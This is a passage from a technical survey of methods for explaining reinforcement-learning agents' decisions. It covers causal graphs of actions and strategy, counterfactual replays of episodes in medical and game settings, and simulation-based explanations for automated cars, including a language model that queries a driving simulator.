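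A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, predicts the later action. It trains on runs of states and actions, and the correct answer in training is the next action that lies on the same causal chain. If its prediction appears in the chain of the current action, the explanation includes it. Asked why it trained a marine instead of building barracks, the agent's answer is that it has fewer units than the best number, 18, and that training a marine enables it to attack. (The worked example has 10 units now and 5 at the point where the choice would change, so the origin of the 18 is unclear.)

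The network learns which action usually comes next, which can differ from the action that the current one enables. An agent might always build a depot shortly before an attack that it could have launched without it. Only the hand-drawn graph guards against this mistake. A direct test would be to remove the earlier action and check whether the later one was still possible, as Liu and Belle do with action histories.

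### Learning the arrows from play

The main practical weakness of both models is that an expert has to draw the graph. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) removed that requirement in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, although someone still has to supply the variables. Their program draws an arrow from a variable at one step to a variable at the next unless the two are statistically independent once all the other current variables, including the action, are known.

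Fitting a separate graph for each action would split the data into small portions, and it would be impossible for continuous actions such as the throttle of an engine. So the program learns one graph and then works out which arrows matter under a given action. For each variable $j$ at the next step, a neural network gives current state variable $i$ the weight

$$\alpha_i^j = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q^j)}{1 + \sum_{i'} \exp(k_{i'} \cdot q^j)}$$

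where $k_i$ is a list of numbers learned for variable $i$, $q^j$ is a list computed from the action, and the sum runs over the state variables with arrows into $j$. Suppose there are two of these, and the products $k_i \cdot q^j$ are 2 and −2. Their weights are then 0.87 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.12 belongs to the action itself. With a cut-off of 0.1, only the first variable counts as an influence. Another action would produce a different $q^j$, and perhaps the opposite result.

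To explain an action, the program simulates the next few steps using the learned model and the agent's policy. It links the variables of each step to those of the next and highlights every path from the present to the rewards the listener asked about. Because the simulation uses the agent's policy, the later actions in this chain are ones the agent is likely to take.

Yu and colleagues tried this on a continuous version of Lunar Lander and on a StarCraft task in which the agent earns a point for each marine it produces in 15 minutes. In Lunar Lander, firing the engines changes the craft's velocities, which then change its angle and its distance from the target. In the StarCraft task, the program found without help that barracks require a supply depot and produce marines, and that the number of depots limits the number of marines. These relationships explain why the agent builds depots even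 though they earn no points themselves.

The graph learned from the agent's data had no arrow from workers to money, although more workers bring in more money in the game. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent had not tried building workers often enough for the data to show the effect. Similarly, the lander's graph had no arrows into the variable for coming to rest. They take this to show that resting was not an important consideration in the policy. That seems too strong, because the recorded flights may have varied too little to reveal an arrow.

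In a simple environment that Yu and colleagues built to contain misleading correlations, the program identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly. Keeping every possible arrow and relying on the weights alone gave 90.0%, and in StarCraft it led to explanations such as the number of depots growing naturally with time. The 99.3% accuracy may not carry over to other problems. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025), whose method learns causal graphs to train agents rather than to explain them, reports a match of about 90% with the true graph in a simulated chemistry benchmark.

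### Graphs of strategy

Labelling arrows with actions works poorly when an agent commands many units at once. The graph fills with obvious facts, such as that an attacking unit damages the enemy's base, and reveals little about strategy. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) therefore drops the labels and looks for influences between strategic quantities. Its main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research, where the variables are the blue and red sides' counts of each unit type. Experts choose these variables, and the program finds the arrows from replays of a trained agent.

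For each ordered pair of variables, the program fits a model that predicts the next change in variable $i$ from variable $j$ and all the others. The model, called BART, adds up many small decision trees and gives a range of plausible predictions. The estimated effect of $j$ on $i$ in a given situation is

$$\tau_{ji} = f_i(\kappa_j = 1,\ \text{rest}) - f_i(\kappa_j = 0,\ \text{rest})$$

where $f_i$ is the fitted model, and 0 and 1 stand for the average value of $\kappa_j$ and one standard deviation above it. The program draws an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimates are all positive or all negative. A *global* graph pools the whole set of replays, while a *local* graph covers one moment of play and gives each arrow a strength.

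In one position, the local graph linked blue barracks to blue Ranged units, and blue Ranged units to fewer red Heavy units. Soon afterwards, the agent built a barracks and produced a Ranged unit, which destroyed a red Heavy. The graph also had negative arrows in both directions between blue Heavy and blue Ranged units, although no rule of the game makes one reduce the other. Zhang and colleagues interpret this loop as a trade-off in what the agent produces, so these arrows reflect both the rules of the game and the players' habits.

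The experiments tested the method on two single-agent problems and two with several agents. CartPole involves balancing a pole on a cart, and PongDuel is a table-tennis video game. The accuracy columns show how often each method predicted the agent's action from the state, and the time columns show how long it took to build a graph. PC and FCI are established algorithms that rely on independence tests.

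| Environment | Variables | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | PC | FCI | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 s | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 s | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 s | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

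The time saving is clear, since 14 variables need only 182 pairwise effects, but the accuracy is harder to interpret. BART combines many trees, so it might beat a single tree even without a causal graph. Zhang and colleagues did not test BART on its own, and they left out every situation in which the graph had no arrow into the action. The graphs in this test also included the action as a variable, whereas the MicroRTS graphs used for explanation link only unit counts.

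Some arrows depend on the cut-off. Raising it from 90% to 95% removed five arrows from a MicroRTS graph, including the one from red barracks to red Heavy units, even though barracks produce Heavy units. Raising it to 99% removed three more, including both arrows in the loop between blue Heavy and blue Ranged units.

Eight people with at least seven years' experience of strategy games tried the system. They rated the local graphs 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agents and 4.38 for containing enough information. The global graphs scored 4.50 and 3.75, and one participant pointed out that they did not show whether an influence was positive or negative. The loop between Heavy and Ranged units also confused this participant, who saw it as a trade-off only after the experimenter explained it.

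The participants also answered questions about what would happen next. With local graphs they got 8 out of 8 right, compared with 4 out of 8 when they could look back at earlier states and see Shapley-based scores for each feature. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory, and at least one question was close to asking what the arrows showed. It asked which of the agent's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units. Trust ratings were also high, between 4.00 and 4.75, but the study did not check whether people trusted the graphs less when the graphs were wrong.

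CausalXRL learns from recorded play, so its arrows are causal only if no unrecorded factor influences both of the variables an arrow connects. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, intervene instead. They add a small random shift to each action before the agent carries it out, record the total reward, and learn a single summary variable that accounts for how the shifts change the reward. In tests on a pendulum and a table-tennis robot, this revealed biases and typical failures in the policies. The method explains why a policy succeeds or fails, but not why the policy selects an action. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a smaller experiment that learns a model of the environment alongside the policy and uses the model to score state features. The scores varied 82% less than random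 scores, which are a weak baseline.

### Effects that were not reasons

An action can have a good effect that was not a reason the agent took it. Suppose the robot's short path starts with a charging pad worth 2, whether or not the robot gets through. On a dry day, the short path is worth 9 and the long path 6. Without the pad, the short path would still be worth 7, so the robot would have taken it anyway. On a wet day, the short path is worth 7 with the pad and 5 without it, so the robot takes it only because of the pad. An action influence model correctly gives the same chain on both days, from the short path to a charged battery to a reward, but that chain is a reason for the choice only on the wet day.

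Madumal and colleagues accept the general point, writing in their paper on distal explanations that action influence models show why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. They added the decision tree for this reason. Zhang and colleagues likewise present their graphs as stand-ins for the agent's behaviour that do not recover its internal reasoning.

The usual defence of explaining an action by its effects is that people explain purposeful behaviour by its goals. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) argues that people tend to look for goals, desires or rewards rather than lists of the state features behind an action. Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft explanations also helped people predict what the agent would do. A better argument is that the effect does explain the action, in the sense that it shaped what the agent learned. Trial and error strengthens actions that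 have led to reward, so an agent that builds depots probably does so because depots led to marines and victories during training.

That argument supports the existence of some chain from the action to the reward, but not necessarily the chain the program prints, as the charging pad example shows. People's preference for explanations that cite goals is also weak evidence for the printed chain. In an experiment by Fritz Heider that Miller describes, people watched moving geometric shapes and described them as having intentions and emotions. Because people see purposes even in shapes, their satisfaction with an explanation doesn't show that the agent has the purpose it cites.

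Interfering with the effect would provide better evidence. Miller repeats Tania Lombrozo's comparison of Romeo with iron filings. If a wall stood between Romeo and Juliet, he would climb it or knock it down, while filings drawn towards a magnet would stop at the wall. An experimenter could give the StarCraft agent the extra depots and see whether it turned to something else, or prevent it from building depots and see whether it found another way to enlarge its army.

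A trained agent with a fixed policy might keep building depots even if the experimenter changed the rules so that depots no longer allowed more units. That would show that its present choice does not respond to this effect, but the effect could still be why it learned to build depots. To test that, the experimenter would have to train a new agent under the changed rules. One test is enough for a planner that solves its problem afresh, because it will drop the action as soon as its model no longer contains the effect that made the difference.

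Knowing what the agent expected would also help. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) record the agent's expectations during training, in a form guaranteed to agree with its estimates of each action's value. In blackjack, they compare the expectations of a well-trained agent, and of one that learned from too little data, with simulations of how play would actually go. An explanation based only on the simulations would miss any false expectation behind a choice.

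*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) includes a similar requirement in its definition of intention. It proves that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. This supports Yu and colleagues' decision to explain their StarCraft agent with the same model that trained it. Their model lacked the arrow from workers to money. If the agent had built a worker, "to earn more money" would have correctly described the effect in the game, but training inside that model could hardly have taught the agent to build workers for that reason.

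## How an episode would have gone with different actions

An action influence model describes what an action generally leads to, but after a bad result, people often want to know whether a different action would have gone better on that occasion. Suppose a doctor gives a patient treatment A, the patient does not recover, and the family asks whether treatment B would have worked. Among patients in this condition, A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.8. But A's failure is evidence about this particular patient, so the probability that B would have worked for them may differ from 0.8, and it cannot be calculated from the two success rates alone.

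### Why the success rates leave the answer open

Suppose that unmeasured facts about each patient settle in advance whether A would work and whether B would work. There are then four kinds of patient. If $x$ is the share who would recover with A but not with B, the success rates determine the other three shares:

| Would recover with | Share of patients | $x = 0$ | $x = 0.12$ | $x = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
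| A only | $x$ | 0 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Both | $0.6 - x$ | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| B only | $0.2 + x$ | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| Neither | $0.2 - x$ | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 |

This patient is one of the 40% whom A does not help. The chance that B would have worked is the share of that group who recover with B only:

$$\frac{0.2 + x}{0.4}$$

No share can be negative, so $x$ lies between 0 and 0.2, and the answer can be anything from 0.5 to 1. If a patient's response to A is independent of their response to B, then $x = 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ and the answer is 0.8, the same as before the treatment.

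A larger trial would measure the success rates more precisely but would not reveal $x$, because nobody can give the same patient both treatments in the same circumstances. An MDP doesn't determine $x$ either, because its transition probabilities contain only the success rates.

To get a single answer, we need a structural causal model in which a noise term at each step stands for everything unmeasured. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) do for a whole recorded episode what we did for the robot's failed trip. They infer the noise at each step from what happened, change one or more actions, and replay the episode.

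The answer depends on how the noise enters the model. Let $U$ be a random number between 0 and 1. All of these models reproduce the success rates:

- A works if $U$ is below 0.6, and B works if $U$ is below 0.8. The failure of A shows that $U$ is at least 0.6. B works on half of that range, so the answer is 0.5.
- Each treatment has its own random number. The failure of A reveals nothing about B's number, so the answer is 0.8.
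- A works if $U$ is below 0.6, and B works if $U$ is at least 0.2. B then works for everyone whom A fails, so the answer is 1.

### The Gumbel-max model

With more than two possible results, a careless choice of model can give strange answers. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, four next states have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. The second state occurred. A simple model lays the states end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks a random point. The point must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, a range that the third state covers under the alternative action. So the model implies that the third state would have occurred, although the alternative makes that state less likely and leaves the second as likely as before. If the modeller swaps the third and fourth states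 on the line, the answer changes to the fourth.

Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with an assumption they call *counterfactual stability*. Suppose state $i$ occurred, and a change of action takes the probabilities from $p$ to $p'$. Another state $j$ could have occurred instead only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

so the change has to favour $j$ over what actually happened. This excludes the third state in the example, because its ratio is 0.83 and the second state's is 1.

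Their Gumbel-max model satisfies the assumption. It gives each possible next state a score, the logarithm of its probability plus a random bonus $g_j$, and the state with the highest score occurs:

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_j \big\{ \log P(j \mid s_t, a_t) + g_j \big\}$$

The bonuses come from a standard Gumbel distribution, which makes each state occur with exactly its transition probability. A different action changes the transition probabilities but not the bonuses. In the four-state example, this model gives a 77% chance that the second state would have occurred again and a 23% chance that the fourth would have occurred instead.

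For the patient, A fails when the bonus for failure exceeds the bonus for recovery by more than $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. B fails when this gap exceeds $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. The gap exceeds 0.41 with probability 0.4 and 1.39 with probability 0.2. Half of the patients whom A fails would therefore have recovered with B, so the answer is 0.5.

In larger problems, a program draws many sets of bonuses and discards those that would not have led to the observed state. (A faster method draws the winning score first and then the others below it.) The program then replays each remaining set with the new action and counts the results.

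When there are two possible results, stability means that a treatment with a higher success rate never does worse for any individual, so $x$ must be 0. That seems reasonable if B is a stronger dose of A, but not if B is a different drug that some people are allergic to. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot test such assumptions.

They tried the method on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They recorded 1,000 patients under a good treatment policy and trained a new policy on a model built from the records, which left out glucose levels and diabetes. Standard evaluation methods and the average of the counterfactual episodes both wrongly rated the new policy as better than the old one. No choice of causal model would have corrected the average. For example, the chance that B would have worked, averaged over all the patients who received A, is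 0.8 whatever $x$ is.

The individual episodes were more useful. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge because it had no variable for glucose. This counterfactual was valuable because a doctor with the patient's chart could see that it was wrong.

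### Finding a better sequence of actions

A program can search for the changes to an episode that would have helped most, instead of replaying it under a policy that someone has already chosen. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) look for the best alternative sequence of actions that differs from the recorded one in at most $k$ actions. The limit keeps the alternative close to what happened and the list of changes short enough to show to a person.

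They first use the Gumbel-max model to compute counterfactual transition probabilities $P_\tau$ for each step of the recorded episode $\tau$. Then they work backwards from the end. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest expected reward from state $s$ with $r$ steps left and $c$ changes still available, and let $a$ be the action recorded at that step. The program either keeps $a$ or uses up a change on another action $b$:

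$$h(s,r,c) = \max \begin{cases} R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s',r-1,c) \\ \max_{b \neq a} \big[ R(s,b) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,b)\, h(s',r-1,c-1) \big] \end{cases}$$

This is the Bellman equation with counterfactual probabilities and a budget. With $n$ states, $m$ actions and $T$ steps, the running time is proportional to $n^2 m T k$.

Suppose our patient received A two weeks in a row and stayed ill. Anyone who recovers stays well, and the reward is the number of weeks that end with the patient well. Changing only the second week to B gives an expected reward of 0.5. Changing only the first week gives $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, because if B fails, A will fail in the second week as it did in the record. If both weeks can be changed, the best plan is to give B in the first week and again in the second if the patient is still ill, for an expected reward of $1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25$.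 This plan is a policy rather than a fixed list of actions, because the second week's treatment depends on how the first week would have gone.

A weakness in this example is that the model draws new noise every week, so information about the patient from the first week carries over to the second only if the state records it. If a patient who does not respond to B one week would not respond the next week either, the second change would not help.

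Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to 73 people who had cognitive behavioural therapy for depression in a clinical trial. Each attended between 10 and 20 weekly sessions. The state was one of five levels of severity, the action was one of 11 themes for the session, and the reward was higher for milder symptoms. With up to three session themes changed, the improvement was modest for most patients and exceeded 3% for only a fifth of them. Tsirtsis and colleagues take this to suggest that most therapists' choices were almost optimal.

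That conclusion depends on the causal model. In the treatment example, the Gumbel-max answer of 0.5 is the lowest the success rates allow, so the small improvements may partly reflect an assumption that makes bad results hard to avoid. The model also has only five states, so it can't distinguish between patients with the same severity score, even when a therapist would know that they need very different sessions.

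For one patient, three changes would have improved the outcome by 9.5% on average. The program recommended replacing some sessions on cognitive restructuring, which works on negative thoughts, with behavioural activation, which gets people doing things again. The changes came mainly at the start of a relapse. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, because restructuring is very hard to apply when symptoms are severe. Her opinion supports the advice as general practice, but she could not confirm that this patient would have done better. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test whether such explanations help therapists, and they say the explanations' usefulness depends crucially on the causal model.

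### When the state is a set of measurements

Blood pressure and oxygen levels vary continuously. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) handles such measurements with models in which exactly one noise value fits each observed step. Suppose a model predicts an organ-failure score of 8 for a patient, with a typical error of 2, and the actual score is 10. The noise is then $(10 - 8)/2 = +1$. If the model predicts 6 with a typical error of 1 for a different dose, the replayed score is $6 + 1 = 7$. Because the noise is known exactly, the model gives a single outcome for any sequence of actions, so the best alternative is a fixed list of actions.

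They prove that if each measurement has its own noise term, any two models of this kind that agree on the transition probabilities also agree on every counterfactual. This solves the identification problem only if one accepts that kind of model. In their experiments, such a model implies that a patient who did worse than predicted on one dose would also have done worse than predicted on any other, by the same multiple of the typical prediction error.

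The search is harder with continuous measurements than with discrete states. The backward method saves work when different sequences of actions lead to the same state, but with continuous measurements almost every sequence leads to a different state. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that solves every case quickly.

The program uses A* search, which always extends the partial action sequence with the highest sum of the reward so far and an upper bound on the reward still to come. The bounds rely on the assumption that similar states develop similarly under the same action and noise. The program computes bounds for a sample of states and extends them to nearby states with an allowance for distance. Because the bounds are never too low, the search cannot discard the best sequence. With 12 steps, 25 actions and up to three changes,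 there are about 3 million possible sequences, but the search took about as much work as checking 7,355.

The data came from 15,992 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, their doctors chose among five levels of fluids and five of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Changing up to three of these choices per patient would have improved the total organ-failure score by a median of 5%. The improvement was at least 15% for 176 patients, and Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez suggest that experts look at these cases more closely. In one of them, giving more fluids early and replacing some later fluids with vasopressors would have improved the score by 19.9%.

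These results assume that nothing outside the records influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' progress. That is doubtful in intensive care, where doctors can see that a patient is sicker than the records show and treat them more aggressively. The model may then attribute the effects of the illness to the treatment. An unusually large predicted improvement is therefore a good reason to read the patient's notes, but weak evidence that the doctor made a mistake.

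### Ranges instead of single numbers

Another response to the identification problem is to report every answer that the transition probabilities allow. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, compute the lowest and highest counterfactual probability over all compatible causal models. Earlier methods had to solve an optimisation problem that grows exponentially with the size of the MDP, but they prove that for MDPs the solution reduces to short formulas.

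Without further assumptions, their formulas give a range of 0.5 to 1 for the patient. Ranges this wide soon become useless over many steps, so they add two assumptions, stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity means that a result that occurred cannot become less likely in the replay than it would ordinarily be, and a result that could have occurred but did not cannot become more likely. The Gumbel-max model sometimes violates the second part. In one of their examples, it raises the probability of a state that could have occurred in the real episode but did not from 0.6 to 0.65.

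For the patient, monotonicity means that B has at least its ordinary 0.2 chance of failing, so the range becomes 0.5 to 0.8. Stability alone gave exactly 0.5 before, rather than a range, because Oberst and Sontag apply it to every result that might have occurred, including A's successes, which forces $x$ to be 0. Lally and colleagues apply it only to the result that did occur, so their range includes models in which B would have failed for some of the people whom A cured.

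They also look for robust policies, which have the best worst-case reward over the whole range. In a sepsis simulation, the average worst-case value was 1,660 for these policies and −85 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model. The robust policies had to score higher because they maximise the quantity being compared, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on an untestable choice of model. The results for average reward were mixed, and the Gumbel-max policy did better for one sepsis patient with a catastrophic record.

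The ranges are more informative in some environments than in others. Their average width was 0.08 in a fairly predictable grid world and 0.14 in the sepsis simulation, but 0.55 in a noisier version of the grid.

All of this assumes the success rates are known exactly. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for errors in estimating them from data. If A's success rate is known only to be between 0.55 and 0.65, and B's between 0.75 and 0.85, the range for the patient widens from 0.5–0.8 to about 0.29–0.85.

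They then search for the smallest number of changed actions that would guarantee a chosen expected reward under every compatible model. The Gumbel-max model often underestimates this number. Explanations of outcomes also depend on the foil, the alternative that the actual outcome is compared with. In one grid-world episode that ended in a fire, changing one action was enough for most of the replayed paths to avoid the fire, but two changes were needed for more than 60% of them to reach the goal.

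Lally and colleagues compare these minimal changes to actual causes, since both identify actions that made a difference and leave out the rest. The Halpern-Pearl test needs a known causal model and known noise, whereas their method needs neither, but it can only show a difference in the expected result. (With several agents, similar reasoning can help to divide responsibility for an outcome.)

### When the record stops mattering

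An alternative episode can move so far from the real one that the record no longer affects the answer. Suppose a patient's severity can change by at most one level a week. In the record, the patient is at level 4, so the next level is 3 or 4. In the alternative, the patient has improved to level 1, so the next level is 0, 1 or 2. The Gumbel-max model has a separate bonus for each next state, and the recorded transition from level 4 gives no information about the bonuses for levels 0, 1 and 2. The replay then uses the ordinary transition probabilities, and from that point on the answer describes patients in general rather than this one.

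Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that earlier methods, including that of Tsirtsis and colleagues, did not account for this. They define the record as having influence on a step if the real and alternative versions of that step share at least one possible next state. Their program removes actions that lead to steps without influence. If this rule is too strict, it may leave hardly any alternatives to the record, which is little help when the record ends in disaster. A looser version therefore requires influence at least once over a given number of steps, rather than at every step. In a grid world and two medical simulations, they found optimal or nearly optimal alternatives that the record still influenced.

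The yes-or-no definition is fragile because a next state with a tiny probability counts as much as a likely one. In the therapy model, every change of severity has a nonzero probability, so the record would always count as having influence, however little it affected the probabilities.

Also, the loss of influence comes from the Gumbel-max model and may not be true of the patient. Suppose the hospital records "recovered with A" and "recovered with B" as different states, and does the same for failures. The treatments now have no next state in common, so the Gumbel-max answer for the patient rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although only the labels have changed. The formulas of Lally and colleagues give the range 0.5–1 again, because their extra assumptions no longer apply. That range seems the better answer, since the failure of A may still be informative about the patient.

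### Explaining a choice or judging it in hindsight

Suppose the doctor gave B and it failed. The chance that A would have worked is $x/0.2$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Even if it is 1, the doctor was right to choose B, because the doctor could learn that this patient needed A only from B's failure. As with the robot that failed on dry ground, the counterfactual is about the outcome, not the quality of the choice. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that a sequence of actions can look suboptimal in retrospect even when it came from an optimal policy.

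If the doctor gave A, the alternative was better even beforehand, by 0.8 to 0.6. It therefore helps to evaluate each suggested change twice, once with the counterfactual probabilities and once with the ordinary ones. If the change is an improvement both times, the decision was poor, but if it is an improvement only with the counterfactual probabilities, the decision was unlucky. The improvements reported for the therapy and sepsis patients were calculated with counterfactual dynamics, so on their own they do not separate poor choices from bad luck.

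Some questions need both evaluations. Oberst and Sontag mention medical malpractice, where the patient has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that the injury would not have happened otherwise. The ordinary probabilities are relevant to the first point and the counterfactual ones to the second. If a court asks whether B would more likely than not have cured the patient, a range of 0.29 to 0.85 does not answer the question, because it includes values both above and below 0.5.

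Even a justified criticism does not explain why the doctor chose A. The doctor may not have known about B, or the hospital may have run out of it. A replay can show part of the calculation behind a planner's choice if it uses the planner's own model, as in Oberst and Sontag's sepsis experiment. The new policy stopped treatment because its model predicted a quick discharge. The replayed episodes, shown beside the record of a patient who had died, were wrong about the patient but correctly showed the prediction behind the policy's choice.

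## Explaining decisions when several agents interact

Replaying an episode with a changed action is harder when other agents can respond to the change. Suppose an automated car moved left, and in the replay it stays in its lane. The driver behind may now brake, and a driver who merged may decide to wait. Their recorded actions may not match what they would do in the replay, so the replay must include a model of how each of them decides.

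*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a causal graph of every influence between the vehicles' states, actions and rewards would also be hard to read, might grow too large to use, and would often need recomputing as traffic changed. The paper's method, CEMA, therefore doesn't use a fixed graph. It needs only a probabilistic model that can simulate the scene forward from a given moment, which many planners already contain.

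### How CEMA answers a question

In one test scene, an automated car is in the right-hand lane when car 1 moves over in front of it and slows down to turn right at a junction. The automated car changes to the left lane, and a passenger asks why. CEMA works as follows:

1. It rolls the scene back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It runs the scene forward 100 times. In each run, the planner draws a goal and a path for every other car from its own predictions and picks its own manoeuvres. CEMA slightly raises the probability of unlikely goals so that they sometimes occur.
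3. For each run, it records whether the automated car changed lanes, what rewards it earned (for travel time, smoothness, avoiding collisions and arriving), and a list of yes-or-no features, such as "car 1 decelerates".
4. To find purposes, it takes the average rewards in the runs with a lane change, subtracts the averages in the runs without one, and ranks the differences by size.
5. To find mechanisms, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from the features, and ranks the features by their weights.
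6. A program turns the highest-ranked items into a sentence.

The largest difference in rewards is in travel time, so CEMA answers that changing lanes will get the car to its goal sooner. If the passenger asks why, it adds that car 1 will be slower, and then that car 1 will decelerate and turn right. CEMA gives a matching answer to the question "Why aren't you going straight?"

To find mechanisms, CEMA rolls back one action further so that the events leading up to the lane change can also vary. It splits each run at the start of the lane change and analyses the two parts separately. Car 1 cutting in appears as a cause in the earlier part, and Car 1 slowing down appears as a cause in the later part.

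CEMA's answers agreed with expert explanations in all four test scenes. The experts had developed the planner, and two of them also worked on CEMA, so this is not an independent check. CEMA still found the main causes of the lane change with 20 cars on the road, which produced 180 features, most of them irrelevant. Its ranking of causes changed little with fewer runs or less accurate predictions.

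### How people rated the answers

To get a human baseline, Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to watch animated scenes and explain what the car did. They selected 25 of the best explanations for each scene. Another 200 people then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, a random mixture of these and CEMA's explanations. Half of the raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold and knew that the car had generated them. The table shows the average ratings that the researchers' statistical model implies for people with no experience of automated driving.

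| | CEMA's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's in bold | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| Not in bold | 3.09 | 3.10 |

The paper reports that people rated CEMA's explanations significantly higher than human ones when they were not in bold, but the coefficients in its appendix show a tie. The significant difference, 0.22, is between the ratings of CEMA's explanations with and without bold type. The broader conclusion that CEMA's explanations do about as well as good ones by non-experts still holds.

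People asked about trust after reading the explanations gave ratings 0.11 points higher on a five-point scale than people asked beforehand. They had read a mixture of explanations, so the difference can't be attributed to CEMA. People who rated CEMA's explanations more highly also trusted automated cars more, but they may already have liked such cars.

### When association is enough

CEMA ranks features by how strongly they correlate with the action across the simulated runs. This follows Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas's theory that people select causes by imagining alternatives close to what happened and judging which factors vary with the outcome. Even if the theory is right about people, a feature can vary with an action without causing it.

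Suppose car 1 slows down in 60 of the 100 runs and drives on in the other 40. The automated car changes lanes in 54 of the 60 and in 4 of the 40. If the simulator decides at random whether car 1 slows down, and nothing else differs systematically between the two groups, the comparison is equivalent to a randomised trial, and slowing down makes the lane change more likely.

Now suppose that car 1 always signals when it slows down to turn. Signalling then has the same association with the lane change as slowing down does, even if the planner ignores signals. More runs would not show which feature affects the decision, because the two always occur together.

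The direction of causation can also be unclear. If the other drivers in the simulator react to the automated car, one of them might speed up to fill the gap it leaves when it changes lanes. This would correlate with the lane change in the later part of the runs, so CEMA could list it as a cause when it is an effect. This can't happen if the other drivers follow paths sampled for them, but then the simulator leaves out the reactions that make traffic hard to explain.

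The difference in average rewards can also mislead about a decision's purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues liken this difference to the average effect in a randomised trial, but the planner doesn't choose lanes at random. Suppose that in the same 100 runs, the trip takes 20 seconds with a lane change. Without one, it takes 28 seconds if car 1 slows down and 18 if it drives on. The average without a lane change is about 19.4 seconds, so changing lanes seems to lengthen the trip. But on the day in question car 1 slowed down, so changing lanes saved 8 seconds.

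When CEMA looks for purposes, it reduces this risk by rolling back only to the moment before the lane change. By then car 1 has already cut in and begun to slow, so it should drive on in few of the runs. A more direct remedy for all of these problems is to change only one thing in the simulator and see what the car does.

### A language model that questions a simulator

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, built a system called AXIS that makes such changes. A language model receives a description of the scene and the user's question, and can then send four kinds of query to a driving simulator:

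- ADD puts in a new vehicle with a given starting point and goal.
- REMOVE takes a vehicle out from the start.
- WHATIF makes a vehicle carry out given manoeuvres from a given time.
- WHAT asks what a vehicle was doing at a given time.

After each query, the simulator returns the vehicles' movements and the automated car's rewards as text, and the model writes a provisional explanation. The model can continue for up to ten rounds, or stop sooner if it has enough information, and then writes a final explanation. In the lane-change scene, one model reported that the car stayed in its lane when car 1 didn't make its manoeuvre and when car 1 was absent.

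AXIS's queries test but-for causes by intervention, so they can separate the effect of slowing down from that of signalling if the simulator allows one without the other. But each query changes only one vehicle, so if two slow cars were each reason enough to change lanes, AXIS may treat both as irrelevant. It also has no step that checks the final explanation against the simulations.

The researchers tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 on ten driving scenes, some of which included irrational drivers or hidden vehicles. Another model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for agreement with the researchers' own. It also used each explanation to pick the car's goal and next action from four options each. The table compares each model's scores with and without the simulator.

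| Model | Correctness | Goal accuracy | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

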